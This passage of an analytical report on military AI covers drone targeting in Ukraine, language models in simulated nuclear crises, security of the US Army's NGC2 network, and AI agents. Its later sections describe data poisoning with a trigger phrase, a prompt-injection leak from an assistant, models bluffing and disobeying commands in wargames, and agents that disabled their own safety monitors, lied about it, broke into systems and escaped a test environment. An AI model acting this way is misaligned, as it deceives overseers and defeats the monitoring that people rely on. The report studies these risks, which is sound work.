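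CSIS puts the gain at three to four times, which fits only if the rate started at about 20 per cent. If it started at 10 per cent, the gain would be seven or eight times. CSIS also says that a unit can now destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This adds little evidence because it follows from the same estimates. At 12 per cent a unit needs about eight drones per hit, and at 75 per cent it needs 1.3.

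The hit rate also depends on which flights people count. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 before the pilot can lock on to anything, and hits targets with 45 of the other 60. Its hit rate is 75 per cent after lock-on but 45 per cent per launch. In a fair trial, a unit would fit guidance modules to a randomly chosen half of its drones and count every launch.

Accounts from the front differ on how well AI guidance works. A pilot in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it. Technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts are plausible, because software can outperform a pilot who has lost the video feed and still do worse than a skilled pilot who can see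 the target clearly.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate is for finding targets, while the 70–80 per cent rate is for reaching a target that a pilot has already found. A drone that had to do both, with a 45 per cent chance of finding a target and a 75 per cent chance of then reaching it, would complete about 34 per cent of its attacks.

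### Mistaken targets and lost links

Both armies hide vehicles and set out inflatable tanks and false guns. CSIS writes that AI can expose decoys that fool the human eye, but also lists decoys among the main problems for recognition software. Developers can retrain a model to spot a known decoy, but this works only until the enemy changes the decoy. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse Russian image recognition. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make cameras less useful, and crowded streets often confuse even good sensors and trained operators.

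Software that recognises a vehicle correctly may still be unable to determine which side is using it. Both armies use Soviet-designed tanks, as well as ordinary vans and pick-ups. A targeting kit from the Ukrainian company ZIR System can identify infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, but a minivan may carry ammunition or a family leaving its village. At a NORDA demonstration, the software briefly offered a lock on the van in which the test pilot was sitting, and he steered away. That test took place in daylight, with a single slow vehicle and no branches or power lines in the way.

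Long flights add navigation errors. A specialist interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

Matviyuk said that at Aero Center the operator always commands the strike, "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow", though he saw a use for automatic targeting in large offensives against targets without camouflage. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times also said it left the final decision to a person. But Kokhanovskyy, who disclosed the 2024 test, is Aero Center's chief executive, according to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026). So either the company adopted its rule after the test, or the test was an exception to it.

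An operator who chooses a target can judge the risk to civilians only up to the moment of lock-on. If the link is then lost, the operator cannot cancel the attack. An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, and Kramer reports that some experts therefore consider weapons with AI safer than shells and unguided bombs, because they can make decisions before striking. That would be true of a weapon that reliably detected civilians and broke off its attack, but VGI-9 and similar locks only follow the chosen object. States are discussing limits on autonomous weapons in treaty talks.

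### Buying and testing at the front

Ukraine develops these drones in nearly the opposite way to the Pentagon, which set Patriot's requirements early and let soldiers try the system late. Small Ukrainian companies build a single function, such as locking onto a target, as a module that fits many kinds of drone. In 2024 the armed forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of that year's production. By the end of 2025 one company, NORDA, had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 modules. Its co-founder Nazar Bigun had been making FPV drones as a volunteer, and turned to guidance after pilots told him that their success rates were falling. NORDA started in 2024 and was on the fifth version of its software by the following summer.

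The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s. Those requirements were outdated by the time the drone was used in Ukraine, where Russian forces easily jammed its fixed radio frequencies. Skydio staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in the next model.

Ukraine also has a large supply of combat footage for training. A defence ministry team called Avengers first trained models on video from roadside cameras, then switched to drone footage when the fighting moved. Volunteers and companies label the vehicles by common rules. Approved developers can train models on footage that matches their own drone's camera and altitude, inside a system that protects sensitive data. The team tests models on separate images, including tanks under nets and in bushes, to measure false positives. Small models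 for narrow tasks run on cheap chips, and developers can retrain them quickly. Zvook, a network of microphones that detects aircraft by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone. Its engineers then retrain the model and update every station remotely.

Foreign governments and companies also want to learn from Ukraine's experience. Britain is supporting an AI defence centre that Ukraine announced in March 2026, according to *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026). A US company has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library for training military AI, according to *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026).

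Rapid revision works especially well for air defence. Varenikova (2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones between November 2025 and June 2026. Nobody is on board a Shahed, and crews can usually see whether an interception has failed. Each Shahed they stop may save lives on the ground, which is a strong reason not to delay such systems for years of trials.

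Combat reveals harm to civilians much less reliably than it reveals technical failures. A unit soon learns whether a lock holds against a new jammer, because a miss wastes a drone. But a strike on the wrong van can look like a success on video, and if the link drops before impact, the unit has no video of the impact unless another drone is watching. NORDA's list of early hits included trucks, but such a list cannot show who was inside them. Training footage may also contain little information about civilians, because units mostly film the enemy equipment they are looking for. The ministry's test images can show how often a model mistakes a civilian van for a military one only if they include plenty of civilian vans.

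Rare errors are also hard for any one unit to notice. Suppose that one Hornet in 100 hits a civilian vehicle by mistake. Ten thousand launches would produce about 100 such strikes, but a unit that launched 50 would have a 61 per cent chance of causing none. Finding the pattern would require pooling records from many units and, where possible, checking on the ground. After the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators used the wreckage to work out what had happened. The drone had no antenna, so it could not have sent the Russian operators any information.

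## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Drones and targeting systems operate in wars that have already begun, but AI could also help turn a crisis into a war, or a conventional war into a nuclear one, if it gives leaders aggressive advice or leaves them less time to think. Nobody can measure this risk from experience, because nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so researchers place large language models in simulated crises and record which actions the models choose.

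### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a single language model played eight invented countries. Over 14 turns, the countries sent each other messages and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The team tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting situations.

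In the neutral situation, where nobody had yet attacked anyone, nuclear attacks made up only 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions. But the eight countries together took nearly 600 actions per simulation, so GPT-3.5 launched an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks in each one. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any situation. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm launched about 20 per simulation.

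*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with people. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three models simulated teams in the same game. None of the 21 possible actions was nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The simulated teams were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon pick out targets. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the simulated teams' choices, which makes these models poor stand-ins for particular leaders.

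The concern remains with later models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, in which better reasoning did not stop models from disobeying their supervisors' commands and launching simulated nuclear strikes.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

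On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal, which declared what it would do, and an action, which was what it actually did. Both sides chose at the same time, then learned each other's signal and action. The models picked actions from a ladder of 30 options, shown to them as descriptions without numbers. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The last ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to destroying the enemy's capital and cities.

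Payne measured bluffing by comparing each model's signals with its actions. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time on the lower rungs, but on the rungs around first nuclear use they went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall, and sometimes went further than its signals on low rungs as well as high ones.

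| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. No model chose any of the eight concessions in about 650 decisions, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear move of any kind.

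The most widely reported result was that 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of 21, saw tactical nuclear use. This is probably too high. Payne counted every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, but two of the higher-ranked actions are threats to destroy cities, which a player could make without firing anything. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold. If those were three separate games with no later strike, the true figure would be 17 of 21, or 81 per cent. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the announcement from Payne's university, King's College London, gives the 95 per cent as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes. Even 81 per cent is very high, but a long game counts towards it if it includes a single strike. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*,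 a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that actions ranked at or above a tactical strike made up at most 11 per cent of any model's choices.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the game escalated. To imitate the confusion of war, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three rungs higher. In one of these two games, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a campaign of tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which the rule turned into an attack on cities. The critique counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games and objects that they only ever made actions more severe.

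### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games could run for 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached the tactical-strike rung or higher every time and won six games out of eight. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that it was behind with "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

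A safety test without a deadline would have missed this behaviour. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so their effect is hard to isolate. In one deadline scenario, players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy struck. In another, they were told that their country faced destruction and that they had to consider all options. The mineral contest had no such instructions, which suggests that the deadline mattered, but GPT-5.2 played that scenario only twice. A better test would run one scenario many times, with and without a deadline.

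### Contrary results

Other experiments in 2026 found much more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about what a real country should do in a described situation. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the options were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model chose to use nuclear force in under 2 per cent of its answers and to threaten it in 8 to 22 per cent.

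League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report an even sharper contrast from a handful of games at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AI models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals set by a game cause the escalation, rather than anything in the models, though they say their few runs cannot prove it. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu.

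In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute models' failure to de-escalate to their training text. Published work on nuclear strategy contains much about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

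The objective probably isn't the whole explanation, because models given the same objective can still differ greatly. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country whose leaders expected to win and whose opponent could not retaliate. In an evenly balanced contest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When the country was already winning, Sonnet recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt, but in 93 per cent when that prompt also told it to write all its analysis in English. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

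GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies. It launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs, reached the tactical-strike rung in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, and chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because the first two figures count whole games and the third counts single answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in 26 per cent of 15-turn games. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in set-up. These differences also make it hard to tell whether models have become more warlike since 2024, because Payne replaced eight varied countries with two nuclear powers already in confrontation.

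### From a game to a real crisis

Payne's rules rewarded force. Territory moved towards whichever side had taken the more severe action, and a large enough lead won the game outright. In Touchent's scenario, launching was always the winning move, and civilians were deliberately left out of the prompt. A model that launches under such rules has arguably just played the game well. Real leaders would have to consider their own cities, allies and place in history.

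The stakes were also openly fictional in some of the tests. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues instead told the models that their actions would have real consequences. GPT-3.5 still launched nuclear attacks, so fictional stakes cannot explain all of this behaviour.

A language model can influence a nuclear decision even if it only advises the people who make it. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. The Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning by July 2023, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Rivera and colleagues, and US forces have since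 used Claude within Maven. Staffs usually give a leader a few courses of action to compare. A model that helps write this list can include a nuclear threat or leave out a compromise, and automation bias could make the list harder to question.

The objection about objectives also gives a reason for concern. Governments do tell their staffs to settle disputes on favourable terms, and a planner would probably include that aim in the prompt. If such an instruction is enough to make a restrained model aggressive, restraint in tests without it is weak evidence that the model would be restrained in use.

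Inconsistent answers also make the models less useful as advisers. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. An officer who already favours a threat can therefore soon find support for it.

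None of these experiments put a human leader between the model's advice and the decision. They show that models can give escalatory advice and that small changes in a prompt can trigger it. It is unknown how often leaders would follow such advice.

### The false alarm of 1983

Even if its advice were always cautious, AI could make a crisis more dangerous by speeding up decisions. Payne cites James Johnson, who has written on AI and nuclear risk and argues that shorter decision times could undermine the careful signalling on which stability depends. A mistaken warning is especially dangerous when there is little time to check it.

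Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The computers rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were already very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

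Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported it as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

Petrov was an adviser and could not launch anything himself, so the danger was what others might have done because of his report. If he had called the attack real, his superiors might well still have waited for the radars to confirm it, but they would have believed during that wait that warheads were on the way.

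A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to Russia. Suppose leaders need ten minutes to decide and send orders, and radar can confirm or rule out an attack 15 minutes after the first alarm. They can wait for the radar and still have five minutes to spare. Software that assessed the satellite data in one minute instead of ten would help if officers used the nine minutes saved to look for contrary evidence. It would do harm if the military came to expect a decision ten minutes after the alarm, before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. The school in Minab is a warning, because US planners used faster software to prepare more targets and nobody caught the outdated record.

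Better software might also have prevented the alarm, by recognising the reflections or by automatically comparing the satellite data with the radar. This is a good reason to use AI in early warning. But a program that learns from examples may fail on a rare event missing from those examples, and Petrov's best argument came from outside the data, when he asked what an American president would be trying to achieve with five missiles.

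### Fear of a disarming strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on having weapons that would survive an attack. Countries hide some of them on submarines and move others around on trucks. Software that searches satellite images and combines them with data from other sensors might make the trucks much easier to find. If an enemy could destroy 90 of a country's 100 mobile launchers, ten would remain for retaliation, but if it could destroy 98, the missiles from the last two might not get past missile defences.

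A government that fears, even wrongly, that its enemy has this ability has reason to scatter its launchers, let local commanders fire them, or plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives. A plan to launch on warning would make a false alarm like the one in 1983 far more dangerous. Submarines in the deep ocean are much harder to find than trucks, so countries with many submarines should be less afraid.

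Payne built this fear into one scenario by telling the players that an attack might be hours away and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn, writing that "the window for preemptive action is closing". Claude, playing Gemini in the same scenario, began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It reasoned that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war Claude was trying to prevent. Petrov's reasoning was similar, although Claude escalated later in the game.

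### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. The United States, Britain and France committed to this in 2022. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans need to control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

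These are political statements, not treaties, and no inspectors check them. Inspection would be hard because a government would have to open its most secret software to a rival. A state might also see an advantage in weakening its promise during a crisis. Payne mentions experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because the systems leave people less control.

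The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings, intelligence and advice that come before it, or the conventional systems that might hunt for launchers. It also does not specify how much time or independent evidence a leader must have for control to be real. The United States went further in its 2022 policy by also promising a human role in actions critical to informing the president's decision, but it did not list those actions. Under the Biden–Xi wording, a state could replace an officer like Petrov with software and still keep its promise, as long as a person gave the final order.

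## Security of military AI: the US Army's NGC2 network and software agents

In a war, an opponent would try to get inside the systems that inform commanders. In an internal memo of 5 September 2025, the US Army's own security staff warned that one such system, a prototype battlefield network called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), was badly exposed. They said the Army should treat it as "very high risk" because an opponent was so likely to gain "persistent undetectable access", according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

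NGC2 is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace with shared information. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes NGC2's four layers. The transport layer moves information between users over radio and satellite links. The infrastructure layer supplies computers and cloud storage. The data layer gives every application a common source of information and includes AI services that analyse it. Soldiers use the application layer, which includes a shared map of terrain and enemy positions.

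### The memo and the replies

Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer at Army headquarters, signed the memo and summed up its findings: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Chiulli also said that the Army could not verify that the software was secure.

Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance or job. The system also kept no log of what users did. Each flaw made the other worse. If 10,000 people have accounts, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of having their password stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one password is stolen that year is about 63 per cent. On the network in the memo, the thief would see everything, rather than only what one soldier needs to see as on a network with proper limits, and nobody could find out afterwards what the thief had read.

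The third problem was that the network hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. These counts can exaggerate the danger, because scanning tools flag many weaknesses that no attacker could use, but the Army can't tell which ones matter until someone has assessed them. Chiulli thought haste was partly to blame. The memo, as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, describes "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Anduril, the defence company leading the work, had boasted of putting a working prototype into a field test eight weeks after winning the $100 million contract.

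Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Its partner Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. This may be true, since the published counts of flaws concerned other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks.

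These replies are plausible. The developers planned to build for three weeks, try the result in the field and start again, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), so a month-old memo may well have been out of date. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had simply turned on security features that its Lattice software already had and the first prototype had lacked. That would explain the quick repair, but it also means that soldiers received the first version without those features. Investigators cannot use a log turned on in October to find out who opened a file in August. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs among the main records an investigator needs after an AI system has misbehaved, and an investigator would need them just as much after a break-in.

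In December 2025, Congress's draft defence bill would have held back half of NGC2's development money until the Army sent lawmakers a report on the programme, according to The Washington Times (2025).

### Later tests

Army evaluators reported good progress after a trial in January and February 2026. They found that the AI applications had advanced and the communications links had held up, though the trial had not tested the links to their limit. They left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to future tests, according to GAO.

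In July about 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division took NGC2 to the Mojave Desert for a ten-day exercise. By then every application had to pass code scans and a risk assessment before joining the network, and the Army had excluded companies that could not meet its security requirements, officials said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). During recent testing, monitoring software had detected odd behavior in one application and automatically cut it off while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. These measures are real progress on the problem of unchecked applications raised in the memo. Officials told reporters much less about who can now see which data and what the logs record.

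The exercise also exposed ordinary weaknesses. Equipment overheated, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Connections failed fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data that soldiers needed. Cyber defence could not have prevented these problems, but overheating can leave a soldier without a map just as a hacker can.

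The Army declared the network ready for wider use. The Army's civilian head, Dan Driscoll, said the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). The older equipment also has serious faults. In September, III Armored Corps became the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under a new, combined fielding process (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). The two divisions that tested the prototype had about a year to learn it. Joe Welch, who runs the Army's buying of command systems, has said that later units may get less time (DefenseScoop, *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*).

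Since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon rule has required developers to treat code written by AI as "unverified input" and to have a person approve any change AI makes to functions that affect security or safety (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

### Misleading the software from outside

An opponent can mislead the software on a network without breaking into the network. The oldest method is to change what the sensors detect, as both armies in Ukraine do with decoys. This works best against software that relies on a single kind of sensor, because a dummy that looks real on camera may give off no heat or radio signals.

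Corrupted training data do their damage earlier, while a model is learning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of several sizes on text that included a small number of planted documents. About 250 were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a chosen phrase. The largest model needed no more planted documents than the smallest, although it had learned from more than 20 times as much text. This suggests that developers can't rely on a huge body of training text to dilute a small amount of bad material. The experiment does not prove that an enemy could plant a subtle bias in a targeting tool, because gibberish is easy to notice and the models were much smaller than today's best.

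This matters to the Pentagon because it buys many of its models ready-made. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the department would adopt commercial models and adapt them with its own data. The military can guard that data, but it did not choose the public text on which the commercial models were first trained.

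An attacker can manipulate a trained model through the text it processes. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it is reading as one stream of words, so it may follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction from the user. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data from a user's files without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft repaired the flaw and said it had affected no customers. An intelligence tool is more exposed to such attacks than an office assistant, which mostly reads messages from colleagues, because the enemy may have written any of the intercepted messages, captured papers and social media posts that the tool reads.

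A tool that only summarises documents might respond to such text by leaving out a report or stressing the wrong one. Software that can also search other systems, send messages or change files could do more damage.

### The Pentagon's Agent Network

Software that carries out tasks in this way is called an agent. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a question, these agents are meant to notice a development and bring it to an officer unprompted. The official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises rigorous testing and says the network does not select or strike targets by itself. (DOW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name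 for the Pentagon.) Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply much of the technology. The first uses will include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

Continuous scanning could be valuable because analysts sleep, change shifts and miss things. An analyst's note about the school in Minab sat unread in a separate system for years, and an agent that searched both systems might have found it.

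However, producing options faster doesn't give officers more time to check them. Staff already struggle to examine recommendations properly, and agents that scan continuously could add more.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports other doubts about AI agents. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. Models can partly get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps or running ordinary programs. Both take time, so Sikka's argument applies most strongly to answers that a commander expects in seconds. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, has seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but also cites a company whose agent wiped a live database.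 He worries less about a stupid agent than about a confident one that keeps no log and has no person responsible for it.

A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that many offices were starting to use agents and that staff could build their own. The official said that tracking how each agent performs was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

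The Pentagon's plans also fit poorly with advice that one of its own agencies gave eight weeks earlier. On 1 May the National Security Agency and other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued guidance on agents, as CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced. Under the guidance, organisations should never give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems and should use them only for low-risk tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Targeting is not a low-risk task, and it involves sensitive data. The Pentagon could still follow part of the advice by giving each agent read-only access to only a few sources.

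That restriction may not last. The targeting manual the Pentagon revised in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

An agent can cause trouble with no enemy involved. On 3 October 2026, an agent from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was repairing an internal testing system. It treated an instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat service as also covering automatic alerts to the security team, and switched the alerts off. Three days later, another agent removed its own safety monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that, according to OpenAI, both agents had considered whether to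 keep the safeguards and had read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company has no satisfying explanation yet and is investigating whether the models were overzealous or tend to avoid monitoring.

More serious cases came earlier in the year. Agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into the company's own systems and sometimes tried to hide it, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). In July, a group of these agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

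Agents switched off safeguards in the October cases, which weakens the argument for relying on routine monitoring. That argument drew support from *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that METR, an AI evaluation group, began in spring 2026. The list includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all the listed cases, because in none of them had an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs.

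Agents could easily misread instructions on a military network too, because military orders are short and rely on common sense. An agent told to reduce traffic on a weak radio link might stop sending security logs, which use bandwidth and seem to help nobody in the battle. Military staff also use models from the same companies through the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, which offers tools from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

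The break-ins apply less directly to military agents. OpenAI's agents were writing code or taking tests of their abilities, and some could change the software that monitored them. An agent that can only read reports and propose options can't remove a monitor. Classified networks are also separate from the internet, so an agent on one could not simply attack an outside company. But these protections depend on permissions working in practice, and in NGC2's first version every user could open everything.

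The incidents also don't show how often a military agent would misbehave. OpenAI has not said what share of its agents' work they make up. According to Nolan (2026), it did not acknowledge that its agents had taken over a German wiki site until after Reuters had reported it. The military would probably classify a similar incident, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that none has happened.

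### One platform or many

The Pentagon is moving more of its work onto a few platforms. Maven is spreading from targeting to supplies, troop readiness and budgets, Stanley said. NGC2 puts more than 40 applications from over 60 companies behind one interface. According to DVIDS, a military news service, the Army chose Anduril in June 2026 to lead a single data layer for the whole network, in partnership with Palantir. Until then, the Army had been testing a rival version from Lockheed Martin in parallel.

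Moving several functions onto one platform can reduce an army's expected losses from breaches while making it more likely that every function fails at once. Suppose that an army runs eight separate systems, each with a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one will fail that year is 34 per cent. If the army moves all eight functions to one platform and concentrates its security staff there, it might cut the annual risk of a serious breach to 1 per cent. Over ten years it should then expect to lose 0.8 functions instead of four, but the chance of losing all eight in the same year rises from almost zero to one in 100.

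Losing all functions at once is much worse than losing them one at a time. A unit that loses only its digital map, for example, can still ask for positions over its messaging system. Cutting off a faulty application, as NGC2's monitoring software did, limits the damage it does, but doesn't help when the false information is in the data layer, because every application reads it from there. The outdated listing of the Minab school passed several reviews in much the same way.

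The best argument for a shared platform is that the old systems were never fully separate. In 2015 the Pentagon's independent testing office found that an earlier Army network, WIN-T, still had security weaknesses and put the wider defence network at risk because so many systems were connected (Fortune, 2016). WIN-T's security depended on the defences of every command system attached to it (C4ISRNET, 2016). An intruder could use the weakest of these systems to reach the others, so the figure of almost no chance of a joint failure understates the old arrangement's risk.

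On a shared platform, the Army can repair a flaw once, apply one set of access rules and watch all the applications together. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, told reporters that taking apart such a collection of software to scan it afterwards "would take forever". For the same reasons, Agent Network is preferable to hundreds of agents that individual offices have built for themselves, since nobody can monitor an agent they don't know about.

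These advantages exist only if the army uses the controls, which it had not done on the shared platform the memo described. They also do not help a unit whose platform is down. Some soldiers in the Mojave kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. Later units will need the same backup for outages, so they will have to keep practising with it even once they know the tablets well.

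## Weapons testing in the United States and the cuts of 2025

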